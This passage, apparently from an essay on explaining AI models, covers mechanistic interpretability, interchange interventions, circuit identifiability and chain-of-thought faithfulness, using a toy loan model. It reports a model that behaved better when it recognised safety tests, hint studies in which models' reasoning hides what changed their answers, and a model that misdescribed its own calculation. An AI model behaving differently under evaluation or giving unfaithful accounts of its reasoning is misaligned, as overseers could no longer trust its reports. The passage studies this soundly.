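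The compact proofs method scores explanations more strictly. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the model achieves some minimum level of performance, and prefer explanations that guarantee more with less computation. A similar proof about the loan model could show that it refuses every applicant who owes at least as much as they earn and has been in their job for four years or less. If all inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, checking this by brute force requires running 330 applications. Someone who knows the mechanism can see that h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2 in all these cases, so the score can't reach 3. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

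### Finding the parts

An engineer who starts examining a large network doesn't know which parts to include in her explanation. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that she should look for the network's functional organisation, meaning the parts that matter and how they work together, as biologists do with an organism.

They contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy of developing separate explanation methods and matching each one to a user and an occasion. They accept that this has worked well for some purposes. LIME, for instance, has helped people pick the better of two classifiers. But they argue that people can't work out how a network is organised by collecting such results, and that people need to know this to predict what the network will do with a new kind of input.

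Their main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict similar ones. Someone could also have found the fault without studying the network, by trying a label on an apple. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a tester who knows the mechanism knows where to look.

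Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* sets out the procedure in steps taken from the philosophy of biology. Decomposition divides the behaviour into smaller tasks and the system into parts. For the loan model, the tasks might be working out the surplus, giving credit for time in the job, and adding the two. Localisation then assigns each task to a part and shows that the part performs it. An engineer would be able to localise the surplus task to h1 in the original model, but would find no single unit that performs it in the twin. In an optional last step, recomposition, researchers rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned and check whether it behaves like the original.

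Both papers illustrate these steps with Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated the image that activated each unit most, then used these images to label the units in the first five convolutional layers and group them into families. One family seemed to detect curves. They traced its connections back towards the input and found that early units respond to edges, later units combine edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine these.

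The images alone would have been weak evidence, because the units might have been detecting particular curved objects rather than curves in general. The team therefore tested the units on natural photographs and artificial curves, and found that a curve's colour and filling made no difference. They also set the weights of a blank network by hand, following their own account, which covers more than 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. The resulting curve detectors responded very much like the trained ones.

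The parts that matter are not always single units. Researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 "features", including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the units.

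Buijsman holds that a network is a mathematical object, and some philosophers would deny that such an object is a mechanism. This is also awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call networks abstract but say that ontic explanations consist of "real, physical entities". Rabiza answers that an account of a network is what Craver calls a mechanism sketch. It specifies what any computer running the network has to do and leaves out the physical details. An engineer seldom needs those details to find out why a decision went wrong, unless, for example, the hardware is too slow for the job.

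### Swapping a value between two runs

Localisation requires a test, often an interchange intervention, which swaps an internal value between two runs. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, among others, developed the theory behind it, causal abstraction, to define when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated network. Each variable in the simple model must correspond to its own group of units, and changing that group must have the effect that the simple model predicts for the variable.

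For the loan model, the engineer would go through these steps:

1. She writes down the simple model: surplus S = max(0, I − D), long service T = max(0, Y − 2), and score = S + T.
2. She states which units she thinks correspond to each variable. For the original, her hypothesis is that S is h1 and T is h2. For the twin, it is that S is p.
3. She chooses a recipient, the applicant whose score she will recalculate, and a donor, who supplies the new value. The recipient has I = 2, D = 5 and Y = 1, and the donor has I = 5 and D = 2.
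4. She runs the donor's application and records the value of the first unit.
5. She runs the recipient's application, but puts the donor's value in that unit and lets the network finish the calculation.
6. She makes the same replacement in the simple model and compares the scores.

The donor's surplus is 3, so the simple model predicts a score of 3 + 0 = 3.

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own values | h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | p = −3, q = 3, h2 = 0 |
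| Score before the swap | 0 | 0 |
| Donor's value for the first unit | h1 = 3 | p = 3 |
| Score after the swap | 3 | 6 |

Only the original gives the predicted score. In the twin, q still has the value 3 from the recipient's own shortfall, and nothing cancels it any more. Of the two first units, only h1 carries the surplus. Both scores would get the recipient a loan, so an engineer who recorded only decisions would have missed the difference.

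If she assigns S to p and q together and replaces both, the twin's score is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, as predicted. The simple model therefore correctly describes both networks at a coarse grain, but the claim that one unit holds the surplus was false of the twin. An engineer who wants to halve the weight on surplus income needs to know this, because in the twin she has to halve two weights.

The result also depends on which applicants she picks. After a swap, the first part of the score is max(0, d) in the original and d plus the recipient's shortfall in the twin, where d is the donor's income minus debt. These are equal whenever the donor and recipient have the same shortfall. If the recipient had been our usual applicant, with I = 4 and D = 3, neither applicant would have had a shortfall, and both models would have scored 3. A lender that tested only applicants who can cover their debts would therefore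 be unable to tell the twin from the original.

Inserting a value into a model's activations is a stricter test than reading one from them. According to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase her, activations represent a property only if they contain information about it, the model uses that information, and changing the activations could make the model mistake one input for another. A diagnostic classifier trained on p could recover the surplus perfectly, since the surplus is max(0, p), and the twin uses p. But inserting a surplus of 3 into p makes the twin score the recipient as if her surplus were 6, so p fails the third condition and doesn't represent the amount of the surplus.

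One objection to the test is that no real application could make p and q both equal 3, because p is positive only when there is no shortfall. Hybrid applications raised a similar worry about Shapley values. We know the twin's whole calculation, so we can see that this impossible state reveals something true. In a large network, it may be unclear whether a surprising output shows how the network normally works or only how it responds to values that never occur in practice.

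One version of the method replaces part of the combined activity of many units instead of a whole unit. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this could produce "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that their definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations.

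### How much a circuit covers

A circuit can pass such tests and still account for only a small part of what a network does. Circuit researchers therefore use three criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Behavioural faithfulness requires the circuit by itself to reproduce the network's output on the task. Completeness requires the circuit and the full network to keep behaving alike when researchers switch off the same parts in both. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to make a difference.

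In the loan model, a circuit consisting of h1 alone gives the right score to everyone who has been in their job for two years or less. For Ruth, whose score is 6, it gives only 4. The circuit is also incomplete, because with h1 switched off the full model still gives Ruth 2 points and the circuit gives her none. Adding h2 solves both problems, but h2 does nothing for applicants in their first two years, so the larger circuit is not minimal for them. A claim about a circuit therefore has to specify which inputs it covers.

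An explanation of a large network often can't meet all three criteria at once, and finding the best circuit takes so much computation that search programs usually find only an approximate one. The curve study is unusually thorough, but it covers one family of units in the early layers. The hand-built detectors respond like the trained ones, which is good evidence about those units but doesn't show what share of InceptionV1's classifications depends on them or how the later layers use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some published explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for the part they describe.

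### Whether the norm demands too much

Explaining even a few units in an image classifier takes this much work, but Kästner and Crook argue that the approach could still extend to large language models, because researchers don't have to examine parameters one by one. Researchers look for patterns, which may recur many times within a network and may transfer to other networks. Where they lack concepts for what they find, they can invent them, as biologists have often done. Kästner and Crook answer the objection that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain by arguing that a network is easier to study, because researchers know every connection and can run any experiment with perfect precision. They accept that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only where a lot is at stake.

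A Google DeepMind team that pursued this kind of understanding for years has lost much of its confidence in it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which accompanied the team's change of direction in December 2025, says that the team no longer aims at complete reverse engineering. The researchers now pick a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measure their progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for that problem. They try the simplest methods first, whether or not these look inside the model.

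One reason for the change described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for most of 2024. At first the team tried to reduce the error with which the features reproduced a model's activations. It succeeded, but could not say how small the error had to be or what a small enough error would let it do. Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year. The team learned more when it tested the method on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The features were useful for forming hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods were better for detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

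Other reasons concern the networks themselves. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models now also often reason in long chains and use tools, so a single run of the network is a smaller part of what needs explaining.

The Google DeepMind team's favourite example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In safety tests before its release, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognises a test, and sparse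 autoencoders had done no better than this simple subtraction. The result depends on the assumption that the subtraction did not directly cause any of the misbehaviour. The team considers a direct effect unlikely here but says that researchers should check for it.

The subtraction does not count as an explanation by the standard of explanatory faithfulness. The DeepMind team agrees that it isn't mechanistic interpretability but isn't very concerned about that. The team would judge even attempts at full reverse engineering by what they achieve on tasks, so its test is the last part of the norm, what the recipient can do with the explanation.

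How much the norm changes depends on the task. The DeepMind team allows tasks about understanding, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or predicting the effect of an intervention. Someone can predict the twin's decisions perfectly with the wrong mechanism, but the engineer can't predict what happens when she halves the weight on the first unit unless she knows about q. The team also warns that a task can stop tracking the real goal. For example, a lie detector might score well in tests by catching only models that openly admit to lying.

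Four days after Nanda's talk, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended trying to fully understand how networks work. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that researchers have made plenty of progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that full understanding might one day give guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and that the pragmatic approach has no apparent equivalent. The small proof about the loan model is a guarantee of this kind. Subtracting activations from Claude could never provide one, but it did work, while guarantees for large models are still only a hope.

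*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the scoring. A method that looks inside a model takes more effort than one that doesn't, and if both compete on the same task, researchers will keep the methods that do better, whether or not those methods produced any understanding. The DeepMind team partly concedes worries like this. It says that undirected research may well produce the most important discoveries, that its members disagree about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should continue it. It thinks only that the next researcher to join the field would do more good on the pragmatic side.

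Researchers also disagree about what interpretability has achieved so far. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written a few months before the change of direction, lists cases in which interpretability has improved AI systems, including better steering of language models through causal abstraction. The DeepMind team doesn't deny such successes but thinks they came from partial understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both camps, says each has understood something important and missed something.

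The engineer doesn't have to choose for the loan model, since she can meet the full norm in an afternoon. The choice is harder for a lender that wants to use a large network. Kästner and Crook suggest that society might require some degree of mechanistic explanation before anyone uses such a system where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. If the DeepMind team is right about how far off near-complete reverse engineering is, a strict version of this rule would keep the largest models out of such uses for years. Kästner and Crook think the delay could be an advantage because it would give slow political processes time to react.

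## Checking that another analyst would find the same mechanism

Suppose two analysts use interchange interventions to study the twin, the rival lender's model with the units p, q and h2, but they only have applications from people whose income covers their debt. One analyst reports that p holds the surplus, and the other that p and q hold it together. The result of every swap fits both reports, because q is 0 for all these applicants. An engineer who wants the surplus to count half as much has to choose between the reports. If she believes that p alone holds it, she will halve only the weight on p, and the model will then approve some applicants who are deep in debt.

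Two attributions with different baselines can both be true because they answer different questions, but the two analysts are answering the same question about the same network. A norm that requires an explanation to show the model's own algorithm therefore needs identifiability, meaning that the evidence and criteria used single out one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters are fixed by the data and the modelling assumptions. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The analysts' reports are incompatible by this definition. Testing a few applicants with more debt than income would settle the dispute,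 because swapping p alone then gives the wrong score. More tests might not always settle such a dispute, though.

### One explanation or thousands

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a single right explanation to find, which they call the ur-explanation. It is an ideal account of how a model behaves on some range of inputs, given in terms of the structures the model learned in training. They argue from coincidence that there must be something inside trained networks to explain, because the networks predict new cases extremely well, and this would be a miracle if their internal computations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation that keeps predicting the activations.

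Neither stage shows that the ur-explanation is unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this in one clause among their conclusions. The argument is that a successful explanation is probably near the truth, so if two incompatible explanations succeed equally well, the argument supports both.

Méloux and colleagues show that this can happen. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. These methods have different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation has to identify which one the network uses, and where.

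The network was small enough that the researchers could run every possible circuit by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then found 45,543 ways to read the circuits' units as logic gates that fitted the activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units where swaps had the predicted effect. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other.

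As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These are all toy networks, and the problem may be milder in a language model trained on varied text. Méloux and colleagues accept that it may be, but say somebody would have to show why.

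An explanation could be unique only relative to a choice of how much detail to keep and how to measure precision. Even then, there may be many. Méloux and colleagues chose logic gates with two values, which meant ignoring the units outside the circuit and reducing each remaining activation to 0 or 1, and they still found 45,543 explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the activations at every layer, and a complete match would certainly exclude most of these. But the only explanation sure to match everything is the full trace of the calculation, which is unique but useless. Once researchers simplify, they have to decide how much detail to keep. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

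In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not leave just one either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation.

### How much freedom the search has

The number of explanations also depends on whether researchers consider combinations of units as well as single units. No single unit of the twin holds the surplus, but the sum s = p + q does. An analyst can describe the hidden layer by s, q and h2 instead of p, q and h2, replace the recipient's s with the donor's, and convert back. The recipient from the earlier test has p = −3, q = 3 and h2 = 0, and the donor has a surplus of 3. After the swap, s is 3 and q is still 3, so p = s − q = 0 and the score is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3, as the simple model predicts.

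A reversible rewriting of this kind is called an alignment map. This one is linear because it only adds and subtracts activations. Researchers mostly use linear maps because they assume that networks store information linearly. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that one can then map any algorithm for a task onto any network, provided that:

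- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations;
- every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if the activations reveal exactly which input the network received, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select activations that produce the right output. The theorem doesn't cover the loan model, which loses information because h1 is 0 for everyone whose debt exceeds their income, however large the gap. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual kind of language model, almost surely keep all the information when they start training, if we ignore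 rounding.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps on language models with random weights and found that swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time. A model with random weights has learned nothing about givers and recipients, so this perfect score is no evidence that it runs the algorithm.

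The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, and finding one that works on new data is harder. The learned map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. In another task, one of the candidate algorithms never got much above 50%, even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with that of a 410-million-parameter model as it learned the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as a hint that the model stores the relevant information linearly, but say they can't justify the inference formally. The inference is also somewhat circular, because the method assumes linear storage.

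The argument from coincidence has to assume that a false explanation would probably have failed, since otherwise success is no evidence for an explanation. These results show that a false explanation can succeed when maps are unrestricted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can set aside the random models, since their argument concerns trained networks that generalise. They also require an explanation to predict activations as well as outputs, and to succeed on new data. These requirements, combined with the assumption of linear storage, leave far fewer explanations, though nobody has shown that only one would remain. Banning non-linear maps would not rule out the XOR explanations, because Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to whole units and used no such maps.

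### 15,840 analyses of one task

Analysts' tools have many settings, and two competent people may choose different ones. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the same task of naming the recipient. The study varied seven choices: how to search for the circuit, how to disable a part, which altered text supplies replacement values, which metric to use, how strict a threshold to set, how to word the prompts, and which random seed selects them. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run.

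The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Mahale lost 0.3% of the analyses that used the comprehensiveness metric but 78% of those that used the sufficiency metric, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses, although only a quarter of the planned combinations used it.

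A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk systems. Each statement described the behaviour as depending mainly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible claims.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different claims:

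F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that led to claim c. Suppose ten analysts study a network, and four conclude that the mechanism is in the early layers, three in the middle layers and three in the late layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts. In 4 × 3 = 12 of these, both analysts say "early". Both say "middle" in 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and both say "late" in another 6. The flip rate is 1 − (12 + 6 + 6)/90 = 0.73. The modal share, the share of analyses that led to the most common claim, is 40%.

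The real results were almost the same, with a flip rate of 73.2% and a modal share of 41.1%. The most common claim was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers, so a reader given both claims would not know which layers to examine.

Mahale calls a claim filable, meaning fit to go into the documentation, if its modal share (the share of analysts holding the most common view) is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of dissent. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the claim would need a modal share of 95%, 90% and 80% respectively, so it fails by a wide margin. Even a claim that passes could be shaky. If eight of ten analysts agreed and the other two shared a different view, the claim would pass at the 20% tolerance, yet 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts, or 36%, would disagree.

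A regulator might hope to solve the problem by requiring one of the settings. The table shows how often claims differ between analyses that have something in common.

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same way of disabling parts | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

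Of the seven choices, fixing the metric reduces disagreement most, but the claims still differ in 59.4% of pairs. Circuit size matters more than any of the seven. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, so much of the disagreement is about how large a circuit to report. For a reader who only wants to know which layers matter, 27.1% is a fairer measure of disagreement. That figure includes many very large circuits that all lead to the same claim, and disagreement is more common among smaller ones.

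Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of connections, matched in size to the circuits, and ran them through the same program. The random sets had a flip rate of 67.7%, so the discovered circuits seemed less consistent than random ones. But a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and always produces the same claim. When Mahale compared only sets of equal size, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random sets. The tool therefore finds something in the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer.

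Mahale's evidence suggests that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections, and knowing which examples one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Requiring a minimum accuracy might remove a good deal of the disagreement between circuits. The circuits' accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, and a third of them had only ten connections. Circuits that are right about half the time don't reproduce the model's behaviour, so they are poor alternatives to an accurate explanation. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that fitted perfectly, whereas Mahale found that a tool's results vary with its settings, including settings that yield weak circuits. Someone would have to test whether a minimum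 accuracy helps, since circuits of 2,000 connections still led to different claims in 57% of pairs.

The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and Mahale says the results may not hold for larger models. A replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, had been registered but not run as of August 2026. The 73.2% is not the chance that two working analysts would disagree, because the study weights every combination of settings equally, while real analysts may have similar habits. Analysts with similar habits may also agree on a wrong answer. For example, both analysts of the twin could have reported that p alone holds the surplus, and their claim would have fully met the filability criterion.

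### What better reporting could repair

Three papers from 2026 propose stricter rules for mechanistic claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to follow economists, who are expected to state the assumptions that let them infer a cause from their data. They want interpretability researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy used to identify the cause, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

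Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A swap that changes the output shows that the intervention had an effect, but concluding that the model normally works through the replaced part requires further assumptions. For a circuit, these include that it contains all the relevant causal pathways and that the intervention doesn't activate a pathway that is usually dormant. For a sparse autoencoder, the assumption is that it recovers the model's own features rather than one of many possible sets. That assumption is doubtful because a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which Lin and Liu cite, found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

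Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Eight used a validation score, wholly or partly, in place of such assumptions. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person coded it. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what the full papers left out. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

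Disclosing assumptions would have helped with the twin. An analyst who had to write "I assume that no other unit affects the surplus when debt exceeds income" might have looked for applicants whose debt exceeds their income, and a reader could have asked for them. But disclosure isn't enough to choose between explanations, because everyone in Mahale's grid could list all their assumptions and still contradict each other.

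Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), also in a paper called *Position*, want each claim to match its evidence. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs, and illustrate it with a chat model that refuses harmful requests:

- Associational evidence shows that some activations predict refusal. A researcher may then say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it.
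- Interventional evidence shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about that change on the tested prompts, but doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.
- Counterfactual evidence concerns a single case, such as a prompt on which the model gave in. The question is whether a particular change would have made it refuse that time.

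Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for a simple case, since an engineer can rerun the same prompt with the change in place. But she can't tell from the rerun alone whether she changed the model's representation of harm or something else that also leads to refusal.

Limiting claims to what the evidence supports would remove some of the conflict in Mahale's results. "Early layers produce this behaviour" contradicts "late layers produce this behaviour", but disabling a circuit in either place could change the output, so claims about the effect of disabling each circuit can both be true. However, the documentation would then contain less information about how the model works.

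Joshi and colleagues also accept that evidence may identify only an equivalence class, a set of explanations that researchers can't tell apart with the available tests. They can then report what those explanations have in common. If the twin's analysts had tested only applicants who can cover their debts, they could still have reported that the model adds the surplus to those applicants' scores, but not which units hold the surplus.

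*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests. A claim should be falsifiable, so that an engineer who uses it to repair a fault can find out if it is wrong. It should be reproducible across runs and under changes to the data, so that an auditor doesn't mistake noise for faulty reasoning. And it should predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

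One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a neuron causes the masculine form, and every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. No test on that data can distinguish the two interpretations, but tests on sentences about female doctors and men in other jobs can.

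Such tests would reveal the flaw in the alignment map that failed on new names, and they would settle the dispute about the twin. They would help little with the XOR network, because XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, which leaves hardly any new cases on which its explanations could differ. Mahale's circuits don't meet the reproducibility requirement, and that requirement doesn't determine which settings an analyst should use.

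### When several mechanisms do no harm

Not everyone needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can be pragmatic and ask only whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps somebody control it. An engineer who wants to stop a model from producing some output needs only one intervention that works, even if five others would work too. Joshi and colleagues add that she still needs to know when the intervention will keep working on new inputs.

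Some explanations that seem to compete are compatible, because they describe the model at different levels of detail. "The score is the surplus plus the years beyond two" is true of both the original and the twin, and an account of each model's units adds detail without contradicting it. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

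Having several explanations is a problem when the recipient would act differently depending on which one she believed. If an auditor wants to know whether a hidden unit stands in for ethnicity, and two equally well-supported explanations conflict on this, she can't responsibly report either as a finding. She can report that the evidence leaves the question open and say which further test might decide it.

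The rival lender could use either report about the twin as long as it accepts applications only from people who can cover their debts, because halving the weight on p gives those people the same scores as halving both weights. If the lender later accepts applications from everyone, it will have to find out which report is right before it changes the model.

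## Judging what a language model says about its own reasons

Suppose our applicant's lender replaces its loan model with a large language model, which refuses her application. Her file contains a note from the branch manager, who wanted to turn her down, and without the note the model would have approved the loan. When a clerk asks why it refused, the model writes that her income barely exceeds her debt and that she has spent only a year in her job. An experienced loan officer might have written the same thing, but the explanation omits the note.

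People judge an explanation like this by two norms. Plausibility is how convincing readers find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. The clerk's explanation is plausible, but the missing note counts against its faithfulness.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match what the model did. One of their examples is a separate component trained on human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. This training makes the text resemble what people write, but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.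 Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and pursuing it as an ethical issue.

Language models make the confusion easier because developers train them to write coherent, helpful text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answers were wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model explained a correct answer incorrectly. Researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding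 the digits and carrying the one.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Claude gave that account after it had answered, so the account could not have influenced the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, in a "chain of thought". Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on those steps rather than on an undisclosed factor. The chain must include every causally important factor, though it may leave out most of the internal calculation. Its reasoning must also be sound. This last condition is odd, since a model could reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, and Barez and colleagues partly concede this.

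They illustrate one kind of failure with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter might write that the third side is 16 cm, then add 13 instead and reach the correct answer of 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

Researchers can also edit a chain of thought to see whether its steps matter. In one case, they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12, so the step had little effect. A changed answer would be harder to interpret, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone could change the answer.

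### Testing with a hint

The most common test plants a cause and checks whether the model's text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
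4. Count how many of the chains of thought in these cases acknowledge the hint.

If 200 answers switch and 50 chains acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found this rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Young, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Models without this training may acknowledge hints much less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without the training.

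Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which came out in December 2025. Model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The study doesn't cover the companies' closed flagship models.

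DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at rates of 39%, 59% and 74.8% in three studies, with the highest rate in Young's. Young thinks the gap with Chen's figure probably comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on how responses are classified. On the same 10,276 responses, one automatic classifier detected acknowledgment in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. Because the rate depends on the test as well as the model, a lender can't treat it as a fixed property of the system it has bought.

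Whether the lender's staff learn about the manager's note also depends on whether they can see the chain of thought or only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in models' reasoning on standard benchmarks, such as a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

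### What a missing hint proves

If a hint changed the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint, the text is incomplete, but what it does include may still be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who rely on hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. One pair of runs is also weak evidence that the hint changed a particular answer because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, the same input can produce different outputs, and removing a comma can change an answer.

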